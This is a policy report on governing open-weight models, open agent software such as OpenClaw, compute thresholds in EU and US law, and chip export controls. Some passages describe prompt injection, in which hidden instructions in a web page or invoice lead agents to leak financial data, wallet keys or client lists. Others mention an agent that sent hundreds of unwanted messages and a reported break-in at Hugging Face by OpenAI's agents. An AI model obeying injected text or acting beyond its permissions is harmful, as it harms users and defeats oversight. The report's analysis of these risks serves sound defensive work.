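Governments have the most control before a model is released, because until then one organisation holds the weights. A government can require tests before release, or make a developer keep a model closed until defenders have had time to prepare, but only if the developer is within its jurisdiction. Zhipu was already on the United States' Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign companies, when it released a model that American officials called the most cyber-capable open model yet. Export controls aim to limit what such companies can buy, including chips, and do not forbid them to publish models.

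After a release, the large hosting sites matter most for ordinary users. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, and such a site can remove a model, ask who is downloading it, or refuse to list one without safety information. Removal would stop casual users from downloading the model there and break products that download it automatically, but anyone who already had a copy could still share it elsewhere.

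Governments can also regulate companies that build open models into products, because these companies have offices, customers and contracts. For example, Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models on US-based providers' machines, so American authorities could order Airbnb or those providers to make changes. Rules at this stage can address privacy, product safety and dependence on a foreign supplier, but they can do little about someone who has no customers to lose.

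The last constraint is computing power. The largest open models need more than a home computer has, so most people who want to run one must rent machines from a cloud company, which then has a record of the customer. The cost is not much of an obstacle. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The need to rent does not last long either. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models' performance within a year or less. The owner of such a card can connect the model to free agent software such as OpenClaw without a cloud company having a record of it.

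## Can regulators reach agents built from open tool libraries?

The software that connects a model to tools is often free too, and is far smaller than the model's weights. A law on agents therefore has to deal with parts made by different people who may never have been in contact.

### How the parts fit together

OpenClaw, a free open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, is the best-known example. Suppose a shopkeeper uses a phone to ask it to chase an unpaid invoice. A program called the gateway receives the message, and OpenClaw passes it to a language model. The model requests a search of the shopkeeper's email, OpenClaw returns the results, and the model drafts a reminder and requests that OpenClaw send it. OpenClaw records the exchange, and its scheduler can start this loop again the next week without a new message.

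OpenClaw has no model of its own. It works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, or with one on the user's machine, according to *Governance by Design* (2026). The user also supplies the permissions an OpenClaw agent needs, which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists as a key for the model service, login details for the user's accounts, and access to local files. These permissions largely determine how much damage the agent can do. The same code is much riskier with a bank login than when it can only read a calendar.

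Users can add abilities to an agent by installing "skills", packages of instructions and code that anyone can write. ClawHub, OpenClaw's open marketplace, had more than 40,000 skills by April 2026, according to *ASTELD* (2026). An agent can also install skills itself or change its own code, so a test of the original download may reveal little about how the agent behaves a month later.

No single developer has to see the finished combination of tools before it runs. The August 2026 version of OpenClaw alone had 933 contributors, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. The code is also general-purpose, so a regulator could not tell from reading it whether someone will use it to send invoices or fraudulent emails.

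### OpenClaw in China

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. In mid-February 2026 he joined OpenAI and moved the project to an open-source foundation, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). By then China's National Vulnerability Database had already warned that badly configured copies could expose users to attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 copies exposed to the internet and judged 63% of the deployments it observed to be vulnerable.

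The warnings did not stop a craze in March. Nearly a thousand people reportedly queued at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install OpenClaw. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* reports that dozens of Chinese companies released similar tools within weeks, often by building OpenClaw into them.

Local governments also offered subsidies. Liao and Chen's *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (2026) reports that Shenzhen's Longgang district offered up to 4 million yuan ($583,000) for demonstration projects, and a development zone in Hefei offered up to 10 million yuan in computing vouchers. A state-backed computing platform gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens, the units of text that model services use to measure usage, according to China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom*.

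Meanwhile, central agencies were urging caution. On 10 March the national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw's weak default settings made it easy for intruders to take over a computer. It also warned of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Fortune (2026) reports that attackers had tricked OpenClaw agents into uploading financial information and cryptocurrency wallet keys.

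At about the same time, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about installing OpenClaw on office computers. Some notices banned it, others required prior approval, and some also covered personal phones on company networks, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns*. The emergency team also published advice for cloud providers, developers and ordinary users.

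The notices reached people through their employers, who can inspect office computers and discipline staff. The notices did not cover most private users, and Tom's Hardware saw no sign in March of a crackdown on individuals or entrepreneurs. The code remained available, but some users stopped using it anyway, and sellers on a resale site charged about 299 yuan ($44) to remove it.

In mid-March SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active copies of OpenClaw in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine*. By 1 September the United States had more than China. Semafor's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026) attributes the decline mainly to the difficulty of using the software and the cost of tokens. Weekly downloads from the main package site peaked above 1.5 million in March, then fell back to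 their level before the craze. Those figures are not specific to China, so the Chinese restrictions are unlikely to be the main reason for the fall. The restrictions may still have contributed to China's drop below the United States, but nobody has measured their effect separately.

Tencent will close QClaw, its one-click consumer version of OpenClaw, on 24 December. 凤凰网's *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026) reports that Tencent cited business reasons and is offering to move users' data to WorkBuddy, an office product also built on OpenClaw. Regulators can supervise a Tencent product more easily than thousands of separate installations, but the market, not regulators, caused the closure.

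### Who is responsible for an assembled agent

Suppose a firm with ten employees downloads an open-weight model, connects it to an open tool library, and sells the result as an office assistant that reads email and pays invoices.

In the EU, the firm is the provider of an AI system, even though it wrote little of the code. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes the AI Act's definition, which covers anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A business that uses the assistant is a deployer. Someone who uses it privately has no duties under the Act, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

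| Actor | Role under the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the open-weight model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Copyright policy and summary of training content, plus testing and risk reduction if the model has systemic risk |
| Volunteers who wrote the tool library | Usually none | Usually none |
| The small firm | Provider of an AI system | Transparency, plus the high-risk duties if they apply |
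| Business customer | Deployer | Few, unless the use is high-risk |
| Private customer | None | None |

Since 2 August 2026, the transparency rules have required the firm to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

Whether the assistant is high-risk depends on its intended use. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, gives the example of a document summariser that a company connects to hiring records and uses to rank applicants. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 that would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if other materials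 suggested those uses were feasible.

A customer who turns the assistant into a hiring tool can become the tool's legal provider. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original firm must then share documentation, explain known weaknesses and allow testing. The firm is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its product for high-risk use. In that case, the customer may have to prove the safety of a system it does not fully understand.

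One company can be both provider and deployer, so *Mind The Gap* (2026) overstates the legal problem when it argues that the division between the two roles collapses once a deployer puts an open-weight model into an agent loop and connects it to a live database. The practical problem is that responsibility may fall on someone who can do little to meet it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model's developer cannot foresee every set of tools it will be used with, while the firm that chooses the tools usually knows less about the model.

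Now suppose the assistant opens an invoice containing hidden instructions and emails a customer's client list to a thief. If the model is not in the systemic-risk class, the AI Act does not require its developer to test how it behaves inside an agent. The library's developers have no such duty either. The firm must make the assistant secure under the Act only if it is high-risk, and then only from December 2027. The Act therefore requires nobody to test this combination for this attack.

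Other laws fill part of the gap. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, 2026), those that can apply include the EU's data protection law, the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of digital products, and the revised Product Liability Directive. The customer must protect personal data whatever software it uses. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) found that by mid-2026 no major jurisdiction had passed a law directly on liability for agents' actions. It advises companies to assume that the deployer will be liable unless a contract allocates liability differently.

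In China, selling the assistant to outside customers would probably count as offering it to the public, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The seller would then have to file its algorithm and its generative AI service with the authorities, which in practice requires a local presence. Failure to comply can bring a fine of up to 100,000 yuan ($14,700) or, more seriously for a small firm, an order to shut down or the loss of its business licence.

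Reed Smith found that Chinese law does not clearly settle who pays when an agent causes a loss. The Supreme People's Court has since clarified part of this. A provider of software-based generative AI is liable only if it was at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Under the official commentary, more autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. The firm offering the assistant therefore has a reason to test it, although a victim cannot win just by showing harm.

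### Where an authority could step in

Companies that sell access to models have a lot of influence over agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that almost all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. When Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscribers use their subscriptions with OpenClaw, costs doubled for those who switched to paying by use, according to 虎嗅网. A regulator could use this influence by requiring model companies to cut off abusive customers. But an OpenClaw user can switch to a Chinese model, which may cost a fifth to a twentieth as much, or run one at home.

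Cloud hosts can set safe defaults and shut an agent down. China's draft guidelines on tools like OpenClaw recommend running them in a protected cloud environment, which also lets authorities find them. Some users prefer to run agents on their own computers. The online shop Tmall reported a 40% rise in computer sales in March, as people bought separate machines for their agents.

Marketplaces can check the add-ons that agents use. Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks* (2026) reports that about 12% of the skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, had been found to contain malware. Removing those skills would protect future users without affecting the rest. Removing OpenClaw itself from code repositories would have less effect because, as with model weights, too many copies already exist.

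Authorities have more control over agents that run inside a company's app than over those built from open tool libraries. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised humanlike agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps before Chinese rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026.

Websites could turn away dangerous agents if they could recognise them. Only seven of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied published stable identifying details, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. ChatGPT Agent was the only one to sign its web requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify where they came from. Some developers see no need for agents to follow the rules for automated visitors. Perplexity argues that its assistant works for a person as a human assistant would. Amazon has threatened to sue because Perplexity's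 Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

China is trying to make agent identification more common. A national standard from June 2026 gives agents digital identities, according to *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). A national policy document from May, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, also proposes registration platforms where people could look up an agent's developer and certifications. Identification helps most with honest developers. If websites reject unidentified agents, criminals have a stronger reason to disguise theirs as human users.

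Organisations that use agents are the easiest to reach. The Chinese draft asks companies to keep a register of approved agents and scan their networks for "shadow" agents that employees have installed without permission. This would work well in a bank but would not reach private users.

### What governments advise

Most guidance written specifically for agents is voluntary. Singapore's framework, published in January 2026, for example, recommends that organisations assess the risks before choosing a task for an agent and limit its tools. Under the framework, a person should remain accountable and approve high-risk or irreversible actions, and organisations should test agents before release, monitor them afterwards and train their users.

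Hong Kong's privacy commissioner responded to OpenClaw more directly, with advice to grant agents as few permissions as possible, install add-ons only from trusted sources, and run agents on separate devices or servers. Freshfields calls such guidance an "initial sticking plaster response". In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on how to secure agents in January 2026 and began work on voluntary standards the following month.

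Twenty Chinese organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, also launched a "self-discipline" pact on 4 November, led by a research institute under the industry ministry. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures, including stronger security and user protection and faster deployment of agents across industry. Companies under competitive pressure may find faster deployment easier to pursue than security and user protection.

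Outsiders can hardly tell whether developers follow such advice. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of their 30 agents, as of the end of 2025, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four agents had their own published safety report, rather than one on the underlying model. The researchers found no public information on testing by outsiders for 23 agents. Four agents that could carry out tasks autonomously had no documented way for users to stop them.

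A developer may run tests without publishing them, so these gaps do not prove that the agents are unsafe. The researchers invited the companies to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The survey covers well-known finished products, 23 of them fully closed, and leaves out development frameworks. It therefore provides little evidence about agents that small firms and hobbyists build from tool libraries. Those agents may have no company behind them to ask for a safety report.

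### Regulating the use instead of the parts

Because the parts have so many harmless uses, a government could focus on how people use the finished agent. Requiring a licence to write the loop would burden thousands of programmers without identifying the dangerous agents. A rule on automated hiring, however, applies to every employer that uses an agent to hire, no matter how the agent was built. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise argue that rules built around individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise only when people use agents.

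China's May policy document partly takes this approach. In sensitive sectors, authorities are to decide where agents may operate and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the document relies mostly on self-assessment and on supervision by platforms. This focuses oversight where mistakes could do more harm, but the authorities still have to write the detailed rules.

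Rules on use work less well when nobody knows who the user is. Regulators can find a hospital that misuses an agent and take away its licence, but someone who uses an agent to attack that hospital may have no known address and no licence to lose. If the attacker runs an open model at home, investigators may have little more than an internet address, which could belong to another victim.

An agent's speed is a problem even when its user is known and means well. One person reported that OpenClaw sent hundreds of unsolicited messages after gaining access to a messaging account. If an agent sends one message every two seconds and its owner checks on it after ten minutes, it will already have sent 300. A penalty for spam would come much too late, but a built-in limit requiring approval after five messages would have stopped the agent within ten seconds.

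Such a limit is a requirement on the product, so governments would still need some rules on how companies build agents. They could impose it on a firm that sells an assistant, but a criminal who downloads the code can delete it. Protection against that person has to come from the services the agent uses, such as a bank that delays unusual payments or a website that restricts how fast any visitor can act. These measures work even if nobody knows who runs the agent or whether an agent is involved.

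## Do computing-power thresholds catch the models that matter?

Lawmakers who regulate the companies that train models must first decide which companies to cover, whereas a bank can delay an unusual payment without knowing which model, if any, is behind it. The EU, California and New York all define coverage mainly by training compute, so a badly placed threshold reduces it even if every covered company complies.

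### Why legislators count operations

A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, while it learns what a model can do only afterwards. More compute has also generally produced a more capable model. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token of training text, the chips carry out about two operations per parameter (the model's weights) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count towards the total. Training a model with 10^11 active parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but less than a fifth of the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws.

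High thresholds also spare small developers. If a chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the training run above would take 12.5 million chip-hours and cost $25 million, and a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. Few universities or start-ups could afford either run.

The formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts many tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. The compute for this stage depends on how many attempts the developer decides to run, so it is harder to estimate in advance.

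When California reviews its thresholds, it must consider whether developers can tell early on that they are covered, whether coverage is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third. The Institute for Law & AI still prefers compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, but wants lawmakers to make any definition quick and easy to update.

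### How a fixed threshold ages

Updates matter because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that the number needed falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that first took 5 × 10^26 operations takes fewer than 10^26 after about eleven months, and fewer than 10^25 after about 26 months. A developer that reaches the capability a year after the leader could then stay outside the state laws.

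The timing depends heavily on g, and other evidence points to a lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better models raised it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the computing power needed for the capability in the example would take two and a half years to fall below 10^26.

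However, their runs used at most 10^19 operations, and some techniques help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where a technique improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in one of 10^25. Small experiments may therefore understate progress at the frontier. A developer with little compute may also not benefit fully from what the largest companies discover, in which case the formula would exaggerate how fast that developer catches up.

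Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. The law firm Orrick points out in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more developers could cross a fixed threshold over time. The same threshold can be too low, because it covers companies whose models are large but unremarkable, and too high, because it misses efficient, very capable models. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari reviews, recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, while Anthropic wants to lower the American one to 10^25.

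Lawmakers could make a threshold fall automatically as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves sixfold each year (g = 6), a threshold of 10^26 would drop to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. With g = 1.9, it would drop only to 5.3 × 10^25 after the first year. Lawmakers would have to pick a rate, which researchers disagree about, and decide whether to cover the leading models or the dangerous ones. California's reviewers must keep the definition on models "at the frontier", but a model that can help someone plan an attack is still dangerous after a better one appears.

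### What Anthropic disclosed

The strongest evidence that the American threshold is now too high comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less. The totals include reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification from the company.

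On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own can miss quite capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on them. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

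McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, the proposal is not an obvious attempt to burden rivals. But McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures. The company also already has the safety staff and procedures that the law requires, so covering a few more Claude models would probably cost it less than compliance would cost a newly covered company.

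Anthropic did not say which models fell below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guesses that several of the company's Opus models did and that the larger Mythos and Fable models did not.

McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for leaving the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents outside regulation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Lowering the compute threshold might not have made the break-in reportable, because SB 53 counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

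### Which developers the state laws cover

SB 53 counts the computing power a developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes towards a model's total. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would therefore be covered, at 1.1 × 10^26. The Claude models that fall below the threshold are still not covered, because Anthropic's totals already include later training.

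Anthropic is probably still covered, because a company needs only one model above the threshold. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new or substantially modified frontier model, as the National Law Review explains, so a covered company could release a very capable model below the threshold without publishing a report. A company whose models all stay below the threshold has no duties as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The same kind of model can fall outside New York's amended RAISE Act, which shares California's thresholds.

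Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have left a smaller gap. In July 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and a group of technology trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to protect smaller start-ups. A later Assembly analysis lists further changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

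The Department of Technology will instead recommend changes every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the Legislature must adopt any change, which gives companies another chance to lobby against it. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and legislators take a year to act, a threshold that was right when recommended will be six times too high when it takes effect. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, though Ansari notes that the AI Act contains no formula for doing so.

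California may come to rely less on its threshold. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators adopt these standards, they will still have to decide how much testing a company with ten employees should pay for.

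### Capability that training compute does not measure

Even a better estimate of training compute would miss capabilities that developers and users can add with little further training. Ansari reviews research by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to build a frontier-level model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the model makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer.

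Adding run-time compute to the total would not solve this. A model with 10^11 active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token produced. A very long task of 100 million tokens would take 2 × 10^19 operations, about a millionth of the 1.8 × 10^25 used to train the model in the first example. One dangerous task would hardly change the total, but millions of harmless ones could push a popular model over the threshold.

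Distillation creates another gap. A company could train a new model with 5 × 10^24 operations on the outputs of one that took 3 × 10^26. The new model may inherit much of the older one's skill, but California's definition would probably count only its own training, because it is a new model rather than a modified version of the old one. The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act addressed this by also covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. At the rental price used above, the computing for the model in this example would cost about $7 million, so the model would have been covered. Regulators would still have needed evidence of where the training data came from, which a company that collected it through fraudulent accounts would be unlikely to provide.

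### Figures that only the developer knows

Authorities cannot check the compute figures that developers report and, as Ansari points out, have no independent technical way to confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. Outside estimates are too rough to make up for this. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, well above the American threshold, but after the disclosure considered a figure a quarter of that size, which would put them below it. Measurements from chips or cloud companies could narrow the uncertainty, but they have their own difficulties.

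The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether developers keep their models just below a threshold to avoid the law. Tax economists look for similar behaviour by counting how many people report incomes just below and just above the point where a higher rate begins. To do the same for AI, a researcher would need to know how much compute was used to train every large model, including those below the threshold, and when each training run was planned.

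Suppose, with invented figures, that a law sets a threshold at 10^26 operations, and that the trend before it suggested ten new models between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations and ten between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26. If the counts after the law were 17 and 3, developers would appear to have kept about seven models below the threshold. The evidence would be stronger if nothing similar had happened at 10^26 before the law, or at other round numbers where no duties begin. But if the estimates of computing power could be wrong by a factor of three, many models would end up in the wrong group and the gap between the counts would disappear.

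Nobody has published data showing whether models cluster just below the thresholds. Such data is harder to collect under the state laws because developers below the threshold don't have to report their compute. The EU's AI Office could collect more, since the AI Act requires providers of most general-purpose models to record training compute in their technical documentation, which the office can request. The exemption for open models would still leave the data incomplete. The two Chinese open models at about half the EU's threshold are far too few to show clustering. Anthropic's disclosure doesn't show it either, because many of its models were well below 10^26 and the company is asking for a lower threshold.

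### Other ways to decide who is covered

| Basis for coverage | Cost of applying it | Predictability for developers | Openness to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low | High, except for later training | Over the number and who may change it |
| Capability tests | High | Low before training | Over which tests count and what result is too high |
| Revenue or research spending | Low | High | Over the sum and what counts towards it |
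| Designation by an authority | High for each model | Low | Over each decision |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers worry about, and they still catch a dangerous model if a more efficient method was used to train it. But a developer learns the result only after it has paid for training, and testers have to keep replacing tests that models have mastered. Tillman (2026) adds in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving when they get far more compute for a task than they used on any single task in training. A test that gives the model little compute could therefore miss what a wealthy user can get from it.

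Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure between compute and capability that scores how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. More efficient training makes it easier to stay under a compute threshold, but not to stay within a limit on loss. However, loss does not reflect what models learn through reinforcement learning, which teaches them to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

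Revenue and spending are convenient measures for regulators because accountants already check them. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, describes a Michigan bill, HB 4668, that has no compute threshold and covers any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Revenue alone is a poor guide to danger, since a start-up with no sales could train a very capable model on investors' money. A spending test would cover that start-up, but companies could argue over which salaries and chips belong to which model. The choice of amount also attracts lobbying, as the fivefold increase in California's revenue threshold shows. Reason Foundation worries that companies will struggle if five or ten more states each write their own definition, and suggests following common national and international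 standards.

A regulator could also look at a company's computing as a whole. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their sample disclosure, 64% goes to research on making models more capable and 19% to serving customers. The proposal is meant to slow AI development, but a law could use the same figures to decide which companies to cover. It would then reach a company that trains a series of efficient models, each below the 10^26 threshold. An auditor would have to distinguish research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, although some research does both.

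Designation lets officials decide which models to cover. The European Commission can already declare that a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. The Commission could use this power to cover distilled and unusually efficient models without a new law. But developers could not be sure in advance whether they would be covered, and each company would have a reason to lobby or sue over its own case. Officials would also need enough expertise to notice such models.

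### A threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds do not expect thresholds alone to identify dangerous models. Pistillo and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, support thresholds but also want capability tests and monitoring after release.

Compute can still serve as a first filter because the most capable models tend to need a lot of it. McCandlish calls compute an important foundation of AI research. Nesov reasons that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, a company would still need about 10^26 to match it, and more to match its successors. A threshold is therefore more likely to catch the first developer to reach a new capability than those who reach it later with less compute.

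The choice of threshold depends on what happens to the models it catches. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten of the models released in a year are dangerous. A threshold of 10^26 catches 12 models, six of them dangerous, while one of 10^25 catches 40, nine of them dangerous. If each model above the threshold gets a $500,000 capability test, the lower threshold costs an extra $14 million a year and finds three more dangerous models. That would be cheap if any of the three could cause serious damage. If every model above the threshold faced the full set of duties, at $10 million each, the lower threshold would cost an extra $280 million, most of it spent on harmless models.

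## Do controls on chips and cloud computing work?

A compute threshold determines which developers a regulator supervises, but it doesn't stop anyone from training a model. Controls on chips can stop developers, because training takes so many chips. If each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier cost example, a developer needs about 32,000 chips to complete 10^26 operations in three months. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and nobody can copy one the way a hobbyist copies model weights or a tool library.

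### Who makes the chips

A few companies control each stage of chip production, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce an international AI agreement. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. TSMC then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory in one package.

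| Stage | Main companies |
|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon (US), Huawei (China) |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Manufacture of advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) |

Half of these companies are based outside the United States, but American export law also applies to foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology. The US government still needs its allies' help. When it updated its controls in December 2024, it offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted similar rules, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

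### Four years of changing rules

The Biden administration announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, barring Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China (CSIS, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*). According to CSIS's later history, *Where the Chips Fall*, officials underestimated how far a developer could get by combining many weaker chips, and relied too heavily on limiting the speed at which chips exchange data, which proved easy to get round. Nvidia designed the H800, a chip with slower connections, for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The administration banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023.

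In January 2025 the US government went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. The rule also covered the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to the official summary by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

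The announcement left exporters unsure which requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may have used this uncertainty to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said exporters needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. A spokesperson said this had been the rule since 2023.

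Meanwhile, the administration had relaxed the controls on direct sales. From 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell China the Nvidia H200 and comparable or weaker chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions including enough supply for American buyers, third-party testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote users. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that these sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and that the requirements are hard to enforce.

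### Renting chips abroad

For most of this period, a Chinese company could legally use chips that it was not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The administration then used existing law to issue a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip shipments.

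Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s.

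At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took half that many, which would take the same chips six months. A Chinese developer could therefore stay below the limit and still train a sizeable model, but slowly and with no capacity left for experiments. It could rent from several data centres, though the rule adds their capacity together if they are linked to work as one.

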